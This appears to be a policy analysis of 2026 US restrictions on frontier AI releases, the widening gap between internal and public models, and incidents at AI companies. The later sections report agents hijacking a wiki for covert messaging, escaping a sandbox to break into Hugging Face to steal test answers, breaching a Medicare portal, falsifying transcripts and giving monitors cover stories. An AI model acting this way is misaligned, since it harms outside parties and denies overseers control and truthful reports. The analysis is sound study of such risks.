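| The public | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
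| Glasswing partners | Neither model; some kept Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for approved US organisations, with talks about the rest |
| Anthropic staff who are foreign nationals | Neither model without a licence | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Anthropic staff who are US citizens | Not barred by the order; actual access unknown | Not barred by the order; actual access unknown | Both |

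The letter's restrictions did not apply to Americans. Anthropic announced that it had removed access for "all our customers" and "all users", and the second phrase could include its staff. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumed that the company had lost its own access too, but its author described the post as low-confidence and quickly written. Anthropic has not publicly said whether this is true. American staff could probably have kept using both models, since the company knows its employees' citizenship but not its customers'.

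Foreign staff also had alternatives. Anthropic said on 12 June that the directive did not affect its other models. These included Claude Opus 4.8 and probably Mythos Preview, which some partners were still using.

The forum post cites guesses that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, and an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos made research 1.55 times as fast. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much research may have been lost. Suppose that half the researchers were foreign and lost all help from AI. Each would do 1/1.55, or about 65%, of their usual work, so the whole group would do about 18% less. Over the ten working days to 26 June, the group would lose just under two days of work. Employees' informal guesses of a fourfold speed-up would raise the loss to nearly four days. Both figures are probably too high, because foreign staff could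 still use older models.

Neither the published accounts of the letter nor Anthropic's account of the episode mentions a limit on training or computing power. According to those accounts, the letter controlled the transfer of a model to people. An AI agent running experiments on company servers under an American's supervision would not obviously have needed a licence.

The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that, on a broad reading, the legal theory might require a company to get licences for foreign employees who merely develop or maintain AI infrastructure. That would seriously disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers. But Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls in his second letter, before he restored public access to Fable 5, which suggests that internal use was not his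 main target. Lifland is therefore right in principle that the controls held up Anthropic's internal work, but the effect was probably small and short.

### A power built for other purposes

The administration may have used export controls because one department could impose them within days, without a new law or a vote. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for such controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

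It was much less clear that the law allowed this. Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, without receiving the model's weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export, and according to Mayer Brown those opinions were still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

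Mayer Brown thought the government had some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would exploit these models. But requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

Export controls also fitted the stated danger poorly, because they divide people by nationality and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the controls took the model away from everyone. That went far too far if officials wanted to stop only foreigners. If, as Transformer believed, they wanted the model off the market, the controls worked, but only because Anthropic had no way to separate its users.

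Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, saw the episode as part of a broader shift by governments from regulating a model's code, weights and hardware to regulating who may use it and for what. He thought the shift was understandable because, in his view, the most strategically important risks come from using AI rather than merely possessing it. But rules about use require AI companies to monitor and vet their users on the state's behalf. His distinction also leaves out a company's use of its own models, where the developer would be supervising itself.

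### The unpublished framework

The June 2 order required agencies to finish the voluntary testing framework by August 1. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September the largest AI companies had read the secret framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A small developer cannot plan for a review whose rules it hasn't seen, which gives an advantage to large competitors that know them. Groups from both left and right wanted the framework published.

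The government has good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. Developers could train models to pass a published test, and hostile governments could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the order calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified, not the voluntary framework. The government could publish deadlines, rights of appeal and the meaning of a failed test without revealing any test questions.

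The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. CBS News confirmed that month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework itself was still unpublished.

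By early November, the White House's cyber office had refused to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is the most recent known development. The public still cannot tell which models the AI testing framework covers. It is also unclear whether a company under review may share its model with other governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. If it may not, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access its testing depends on.

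### Why critics call it licensing

The June 2 order does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But its disclaimer limits only what the section containing it authorises, and does not prevent the government from requiring a licence under another law. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter imposed such a requirement for foreign users of two named products.

Transformer concluded that the administration had set a precedent by showing it could force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous. The publication thought that truly dangerous models probably needed government oversight and did not oppose licensing in general, but it objected to a decision made without formal tests or agreed thresholds, after customers had started relying on the product. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest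 models, without any law or process. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

The administration can answer that companies take part in reviews voluntarily, that it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a request. The last point is weak because OpenAI had little freedom to refuse. It agreed two weeks after its main rival had lost its flagship products overnight, and it openly objected to the process. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar actions could happen again.

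The charge of licensing is well supported for June 2026, when two leading companies needed official consent before they could supply new models to customers of their choice. It is harder to tell whether the practice has continued, because that depends on how the government uses a framework that outsiders cannot read. The scheme is voluntary if companies regularly release models after their 30 days over the government's objections, but if they always wait for approval, it is licensing regardless of the order's wording. Conner was still calling it a "de facto" licensing system in October.

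### Which danger officials acted on

Officials worried about hacking, especially by foreign governments and criminals who might gain access to a very capable model. This downstream harm was not yet visible. Anthropic said in June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. The administration was therefore acting on a forecast of serious damage, which counts against the cruder claim that governments respond only to harm that has already happened.

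The claim that governments see released products best also needs qualifying, because officials knew about Mythos in April, had tested it and had intervened in Glasswing before any public release. US government testers also helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But the government took its most forceful action three days after the public release, in response to a weakness that an outside company had found in the public product. Officials' earlier knowledge had come mainly from Anthropic, which chose to tell them.

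Anthropic's public system card described in April how early versions of Mythos had misbehaved inside the company. The administration did not mention those incidents in any of its stated reasons for acting. Officials had this information and gave priority to hacking by outsiders, so better information might not have changed what they did.

The second claim, that stopping a release is the easiest step for a government to take, fits the episode much better. The government needed only one letter to remove two models from the market and one request to limit a third. It had no comparable tool for internal use. Officials would have needed to know what the company's agents were doing, find a legal basis for intervening, and then judge technical arrangements that few people outside the laboratory understood.

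The government also paid some attention to what happens inside companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president signed a memorandum on 5 June directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. This could help prevent the theft of unreleased weights, but the memorandum relied on cooperation and also directed the agencies to speed up their own use of AI.

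The terms Anthropic offered the government at the end of June also dealt mostly with release. It promised earlier access to important models and their safeguards before broad release, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It did not promise to tell officials before its staff began using a new model, or to report misbehaviour by its own agents. When an internal OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, the danger came from a kind of use these terms had not covered.

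The order also leaves a gap by defining covered models only by their hacking ability. A model could be exceptionally good at designing its successor and still fall below the threshold, although the gap may be small in practice because programming skill helps with both. The timing of the review is a bigger problem. The 30 days are counted from a model's release to partners, so there would be no date to count from if a company kept its best model entirely for its own research.

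## June to November 2026: the dispute over whether withholding a model lowers risk

If a company keeps working while it withholds a model, the public falls further behind each week. Outsiders could only guess at the size of this gap until 5 November 2026, when METR published its report on the speed of Anthropic's research. A chart in the report puts the company's public and internal models on one scale, so readers can roughly calculate the gap between them.

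### Measuring the gap

The scale is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, and the best models get nearly full marks on the older ones, so the index uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations, instead of a simple average. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with C − D, levelling off near zero and near full marks. Software finds the values of C and D that best fit all the known results.

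Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It has few results in common with the public index, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. The public index still gives a rough idea of what a few points mean. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 142.7 on it, and o1's successor o3, released in April 2025, at 147.1.

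In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, slightly more than the difference between o1 and o3. Including the days in June when customers lost access to Fable 5 raises the average to 5.4.

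That increase looks small because it averages the effect of 18 days over seven months. If those days account for the whole increase, the gap on each day was roughly 5 points wider than it would otherwise have been.

METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Some researchers presumably had the models earlier, so the gap between Anthropic's best model and the public's was probably larger than Brinton's figure. But his period begins just as staff received an early version of Mythos, which was unusually far ahead, and this may raise the average. The figure also covers only one company.

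Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the index rises. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the scores Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, found that the index rose 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.86 times the earlier one, close to the 1.9 that METR calculated from later data. At 2.4 points a month, the later rate, a gap of 5 points is about 2.1 months of progress, and 5.4 points is about 2.3 months.

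Anthropic's staff had Mythos for fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. The average gap is smaller, partly because Anthropic released other models in the meantime.

### What 30 or 90 days would add

Suppose a government makes a company wait an extra 30 days before every release, while the company's internal work continues at the same speed. The public is then always 30 days further behind. The gap grows by the progress the company makes in that time, which is 28.8 × 30/365, or about 2.4 points. A 90-day wait adds about 7.1. Brinton's average gap of 5 points would grow to 7.4 with the 30-day wait and 12.1 with the 90-day wait.

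The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

| Pace of internal progress | Points a year | A 5-point gap equals | 30 days add | 90 days add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers | 21.7 | 2.8 months | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |
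| After Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 2.1 months | 2.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 2.8 times as fast, the top of METR's interval | 43.4 | 1.4 months | 3.6 points | 10.7 points |

A hold of fixed length therefore adds more to the gap as research speeds up. If the pace doubled again, a 30-day hold would add as much as a 60-day hold did in 2026.

The calculation assumes that a hold makes a company wait longer than it otherwise would. Under the June order, officials have up to 30 days to review a model before it goes to partners, but the company may need that time for its own tests anyway. If the review ends within that time, it adds nothing to the gap. A hold also adds nothing if the company stops improving its internal models until the hold ends, which is why Eli Lifland objects only to delays that let internal work continue.

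Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend also depends on the index. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put it on the existing trend on Epoch's public index. On Anthropic's version, it looked like about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He pays more attention to Anthropic's because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop in AI research.

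No index score includes how much compute a company can use on its model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" on their AIs than members of the public do. If he is roughly right, someone inside a company could do far more work with a model than a member of the public could with the same one.

### What outsiders stop learning

METR's chart also gives the best example of what the public misses. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. He had doubted this but thought it a valid reading of the public data, until the unreleased models made that reading untenable. So for part of 2026, the evidence that AI research was accelerating existed mainly inside the company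 doing the research.

Outsiders also find faults that developers miss. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June controls, although Anthropic and government testers had both examined Fable 5's safeguards.

The best reply is that a few trusted outsiders can study an unreleased model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The public learned this from inspectors, and it is hard to see how a release would have revealed it, because the finding concerns what agents can do on the companies' own systems.

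Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private inspection may not be enough. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. A private inspector can check a claim against an agreed standard, but Cotra thinks the field cannot develop such standards while people have to rely on opaque judgement.

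Inspectors can therefore find some of what a release would reveal, especially about internal agents, but they are a poor substitute for thousands of researchers who can repeat one another's experiments. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report.

### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, attacked the June shutdown within days. His team had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser. He argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the real danger was underfunded software worldwide, which the same model could help repair. More than 80 security leaders also called the shutdown reckless.

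Krikorian thought attackers would lose much less. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Around the time of the ban, two Chinese companies published capable models that anyone could download. Krikorian said the ability was no longer confined to one American model, though he did not say the Chinese models matched Mythos.

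This argument also weakens his complaint about defenders. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as good for an attacker, it was probably nearly as good for an engineer looking for bugs. Some early partners kept Mythos Preview throughout the ban, and more than 100 approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. The controls probably did some harm to defenders who had built their work around Fable 5 or were not on the approved list, but the availability of GPT-5.5 limited both this harm and the controls' benefit.

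Krikorian acknowledged that controls can provide "friction and time". Some defenders can do more with that time than others. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97. If all those patches came after the announcement of Mythos on 7 April, maintainers were fixing about 14 flaws a week. At that rate, they would fix about 60 more in another 30 days and would need about two years to clear the remaining 1,499.

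The rate probably rose later, since patches take time to write. Most of the flaws had not been turned into working attacks, and maintainers can start with the worst ones. But the figures fit Krikorian's view that there are too few people to sort and fix flaws, rather than too few models to find them. Briefly withholding a model helps a company like Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of bugs in one release, but does little for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at weekends.

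### Governance by streetlight

Anthropic and OpenAI both told officials about their new models before release and then faced restrictions. Other companies could reasonably conclude that telling officials early makes restrictions more likely.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins apply this to biology. Suppose a developer finds that its next model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and no law requires the company to report it. Its executives may "think twice about approaching the administration", and officials would then lose weeks or months they could have used to prepare. The phrase "governance by streetlight" refers to this problem. Officials see the risks that companies disclose, so a government that punishes candour will see fewer of them.

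At least in the short run, harsh treatment seems to have produced more disclosure, which does not fit the prediction neatly. Anthropic responded to the controls by promising officials earlier access and faster warnings. In *Locked Down*, an August essay, Leicht wrote that developers now "oblige, scared of prompting overreach", and that none in its right mind would simply release a frontier model again.

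But that disclosure concerns models the companies want to sell. Companies have a strong reason to talk when they need the government's goodwill to release a product, and no such reason to volunteer bad news about a model they plan to keep internal. Fear of restrictions could therefore leave officials knowing more about products and less about internal models, and nobody outside the companies would notice the second effect.

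The obvious remedy is to make reporting compulsory, as the state laws partly do. Companies would then have less choice about warning officials. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also want the government to build up expertise and defences in advance, so that officials who learn of a dangerous ability have options besides cracking down.

### Power in fewer hands

Leicht's August essay is mainly about a slower danger. He expects each alarm to bring a restriction that starts as "hard overreach", shrinks under criticism and then partly stays. Officials would rarely need to forbid anything, because once the National Security Agency sees every model first, it can delay a release by testing slowly or by calling back on Monday instead of Friday. Eventually developers would have to ask permission to release a model, and cloud companies would have to ask permission to host one. Officials would often refuse,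 and their decisions would be hard to predict.

Leicht points out that states have often taken control of powerful technologies, such as missiles and supercomputers, and that modern states have seldom failed when they tried. He thinks their control of AI could last, because they can use AI to keep others from getting it, for example by monitoring the production and use of advanced chips. He also worries about safety. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, were able to examine what had gone wrong at OpenAI, but under tighter government control an overconfident intelligence agency might do that work in secret.

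Leicht still expects much of this to happen and thinks it is partly deserved. He accepts that the security risks are real, and wants to spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. A strong reply to his worry about concentrated power is that the government is one of the few institutions able to restrain a large AI company. Without review, a handful of executives would decide alone who gets the most capable models. Review shifts power from the companies to the government. Whether power becomes more concentrated overall depends on who supervises the reviewers, and in 2026 the public could not read the framework.

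*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is leading would-be regulators, including AI executives, to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". It says a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public without an understanding of AI or the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. It also questions the fear itself, because AI may remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and self-improving AI might not set off an intelligence explosion.

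Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have both warned against keeping advanced models from the public. Reason nonetheless treats the safety movement as though it favoured secrecy, and takes *AI 2027*, a pair of imagined futures, as the clearest statement of the movement's vision. Both sides dislike secret monopolies, but Kokotajlo thinks the danger is so great that more people must be able to study it, while Reason thinks the danger is exaggerated and the supposed cure is worse. The objection to secrecy holds whether or not the danger is exaggerated, but only Kokotajlo and Lifland's version also gives a reason to slow internal work.

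### Whether caution costs a company its lead

A developer that withholds its models also gives up sales, and a less careful rival may then overtake it. This fear has some basis, since the government restricted only Anthropic for two weeks in June, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that arbitrary licensing could hurt American companies that compete with China.

But a company can lose customers by withholding a model without losing its technical lead. It can still use the model for research, while its rivals can neither use it nor train their own models on its answers (a technique called distillation). Withholding therefore protects the leading company's advantage, at least until lost revenue limits how much computing it can buy.

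Whether that lead is worth protecting depends on how careful the leading company really is. Brinton adds that the gap itself makes the race worse. This might happen, for example, if a rival that cannot see how far ahead the leader is assumes the worst and takes more risks to catch up.

### The case for holding models back

Most of the costs above concern knowledge, power or the course of a race. Supporters of restriction can point to a more direct risk, that a released model might help someone kill a very large number of people. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that companies' work on AI for biological research will also help criminals and hostile states design biological and chemical weapons. Such an attack could be catastrophic without any misaligned AI or secret laboratory.

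The lack of such a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. Leicht makes this point even though it goes against his own sympathies. In 2026 the visible dangers came from inside the most safety-conscious organisations, but only those organisations had the most dangerous models. Less careful developers and criminals will get similar models later. He thinks it would be dishonest to use the pattern of incidents to argue for spreading the models widely.

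A company that hosts a model on its own computers can add a safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards out. Adam Mcmurchie (2026) adds in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that a published model's defences stay fixed while people keep finding better ways round them. Programmers can repair software flaws, which makes an old hacking model somewhat less useful. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so instructions for a pathogen might be as dangerous in 2035 as they are now.

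This is a strong reason to treat a release of weights differently from a release like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off in an evening. Governments can restrict either kind of release without restricting the other.

**Time to prepare.** A hold mostly postpones misuse unless people build new defences before it ends. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a few weeks might have been enough for the defenders of important software who had early access to Mythos. Biological defences, such as vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens, take much longer to build. So biological misuse, the danger that most clearly justifies a hold, would also need the longest one, and a 90-day hold already adds about 7 points to the gap if internal work continues. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing other defences before the models arrive would avoid some of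 that trade-off.

**Lost revenue.** Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing, which helps companies make better models and earn more. A government that delays sales might therefore slow development without regulating it. The effect could take a while to appear, because investors' money can cover a few months of low revenue. In the meantime, the delay might even speed development up, because a company short of chips can use those that would have served customers for research instead. Officials gave the scarcity of computing power in 2026 as one reason for stalling the wider rollout of Mythos.

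A review of finished products could lead to earlier oversight. Officials who test models before release will learn how to test them, and a later law could move the same tests to the start of internal use. Lifland accepts that this might happen. Leicht is alarmed by much the same tendency of rules to expand, which supporters of earlier testing would welcome. New York and Illinois provide some precedent, since both started from California's law and added duties for unreleased models. But tests of hacking ability would not teach officials much about supervising thousands of research agents, and an agency that specialises in products may continue to focus on them.

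### Too much regulation, or the wrong kind

Someone unsure about all these effects might still think it best to restrict first and correct mistakes later. Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, gives the clearest argument for this in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She complains that sophisticated people in her circle worry a great deal about over-regulation, whose stakes she thinks are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She argues that even badly designed rules will very often cause unintended slowing, which she groups with over-regulation and so considers a minor mistake.

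She also doubts that a society that stopped developing AI would never resume. She compares this fear to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case he never gets warm again.

If a loss of control could kill everyone and a delay means losing some years of benefits, her comparison of the stakes is hard to dispute. People who think the danger is remote will still dispute it, and so might someone waiting for a medicine that AI could help discover. But most people who object to release restrictions on safety grounds agree with her about the stakes and disagree about whether such restrictions slow the activity that creates the danger.

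In Grace's view, a rule that accidentally stops a harmless training run does little harm. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn about a different kind of mistake, a rule that keeps a product off the market while its developer gains 2.4 points a month. The dangerous work then continues, and fewer people can see it. They are not arguing for less regulation, and they expect that some government review of models will be necessary. Grace wrote only that bad rules would "very often" slow AI, which leaves room for exceptions, and her main demand is to stop dangerous AI, which a delayed release does not do.

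The record of 2026 is short, but it supports Leicht and Phillips-Robins on this point. The government's forceful intervention in June barely affected research. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both later said they had slowed some of their training, but their stated reason was to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models.

### Models that employees would not release

By November, some people inside the AI companies were also arguing for non-deployment. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. Some employees wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

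Both companies had unreleased models that the sources called far more powerful than anything on sale, so the gap in November may have been larger than Brinton's average, which ends in September. One public sign of this gap was that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

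The implications of these fears for internal use depend on why a model is unsafe. If the problem is that strangers would use it to make weapons or hack hospitals, keeping it inside the company removes most of the danger, because the company has few employees, knows who they are, and can watch what they do. The model could still be stolen or misused by an insider.

The sources described a different problem, which was that in internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading "cover story". Restricting such a model to employees does not make it safe. It may be more dangerous inside the company, where it can have access to the company's code and large amounts of computing power, than in a chat window with a customer.

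A withheld model may also have fewer safeguards when its developer uses it internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. Chan and Manning had recently written a paper with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic largely accepted the point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases address the risk of misuse, but for the risk of losing control of a model, it matters more whether the same requirements also apply before OpenAI's own staff start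 using it.

Brinton goes further and would let companies use only publicly released models for their research. His slogan, that a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for AI research, is too broad. It holds for a model nobody can control, but a few well-supervised researchers might safely spend years using one whose main danger is its knowledge of biology.

Some insiders hope for a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and customers get the benefits through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. This would reduce misuse and maintain revenue. It would also make the gap between internal and public models permanent, and outsiders would have to judge a model they never see by the products it helps to make.

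The report has limits as evidence. Its sources were anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a journalist. Employees may also exaggerate what their own work can do. But more than two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and they were warning about products their employers hoped to sell.

### When a hold lowers total risk

Withholding a model does the most good when the main danger comes from people outside the company and defenders can finish their work before the hold ends. It also helps if no rival offers the same ability in the meantime. Early access for browser and operating system makers fits these conditions fairly well. A longer or even indefinite hold makes sense for the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, because publishing them is irreversible. In both cases, the company should slow its internal work or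 let competent outsiders monitor it, so that the gap between its internal and released models does not become a hidden danger.

Withholding a model raises total risk when the danger lies in the model's own behaviour and the company keeps using it to build the next one. The risk grows further if the hold has no fixed end, if only the company and a secretive agency know what the model does, or if officials relax because they believe they have dealt with the problem. Restricting the most candid company is especially likely to backfire, because other companies will learn to keep quiet about models they do not plan to sell.

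Many real cases will fall between these descriptions. A 90-day hold on a model with dangerous knowledge of biology might prevent an attack but also add 7 points to the gap. Nobody has estimated how much each extra point adds to the risk of losing control, so weighing the benefit against the harm depends on judgement. The trade-off is much easier if internal work slows during the hold, because the hold can then protect the public without widening the gap as much.

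## May to December 2026: incidents inside AI companies and the official response

On 19 June 2026, a week after the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 off the market, an AI agent inside OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, so no restriction on OpenAI's sales could have stopped it.

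OpenAI agents had already misbehaved that spring, when they occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

On 11 May, hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that internal OpenAI agents had uploaded them. Many of the packages collected public information, including documents from British government websites, but some tried to steal users' access keys.

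The link to OpenAI is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, was most convinced by how closely the packages' activity resembled that of the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. According to Adlam in *RubyGems May Attack*, RubyGems could not establish the link from its own evidence. OpenAI was still investigating the report in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

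The best-known case came in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

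Anthropic disclosed its own cases the same month. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports three incidents, all in tests that deliberately ran the models without their normal hacking safeguards. In one, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

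| Case | Had the company released the model? | Known harm | How it became known | Did EU law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Not clear | Agents took over a disused site; nothing stolen | Outside researchers | Unclear; OpenAI filed one |
| RubyGems, 11 May | Internal agents, according to Kitts and colleagues | New sign-ups closed until 16 May; no evidence that anyone lost keys | Maintainers saw the attack; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI did not file one |
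| Medicare portal, 19 June | Internal agent | Access to non-public files; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records | OpenAI told the agency in September | Unclear; OpenAI has not said whether it filed one |
| Hugging Face, July | Main model: no. GPT-5.6 Sol: publicly from 9 July | Break-ins at Hugging Face and four other services | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI admitted responsibility | Probably; OpenAI filed one |
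| Anthropic tests, disclosed in July | Mythos 5: to selected partners. Otherwise not clear | Unauthorised access to three outside organisations | Anthropic and the British institute | Unclear |

### Real harm on a small scale

In 2025, the claim that an unreleased model could harm outsiders rested mostly on reasoning about what might happen. The Hugging Face case is now the best evidence for it, because OpenAI has confirmed the attack and never intended to release the model that did most of it. The Medicare case is nearly as strong. The RubyGems case is weaker because there is doubt about who was responsible, and Mythos 5 had already gone to some partners.

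The Hugging Face case also shows that restricting a company's customers has little effect on the company's own work. The events that led to the break-in began inside OpenAI before Sol's public release on 9 July, while the government's limit on Sol's customers still kept most outsiders from using it.

None of this comes close to a catastrophe. Nobody died, and RubyGems reopened registrations within a week. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought OpenAI's agent had simply cheated rather than run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

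OpenAI described the wiki episode as misalignment, and its report on Hugging Face discusses reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended. This is compatible with Woodward's view. An agent can break into another company without any wish to rebel, and the company must still deal with the break-in. But a loss of control on the scale that safety researchers fear would need much more, such as a model that keeps pursuing its own aims after people try to stop it. The public accounts do not establish that any of these agents had an aim beyond its assigned task.

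OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards it uses on public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is partly reassuring, because a known precaution might have stopped the attack, but it also supports the complaint that companies put better safeguards on the models their customers use than on the ones they use internally.

Other details make it less safe to assume that a company will notice in time if a more capable model does something worse, though they don't show how likely that is. By May, the agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and some later falsified their own transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the July incident, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI's staff did not know about the message board the agents were using.

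### How long it took to find out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had done it, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. RubyGems also noticed the attack on it immediately, but 123 days passed before anyone publicly connected that attack to OpenAI.

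The Australian government took even longer to learn that anything had happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited 29 days before emailing the agency responsible, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. In all, the agency went 83 days without a warning, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

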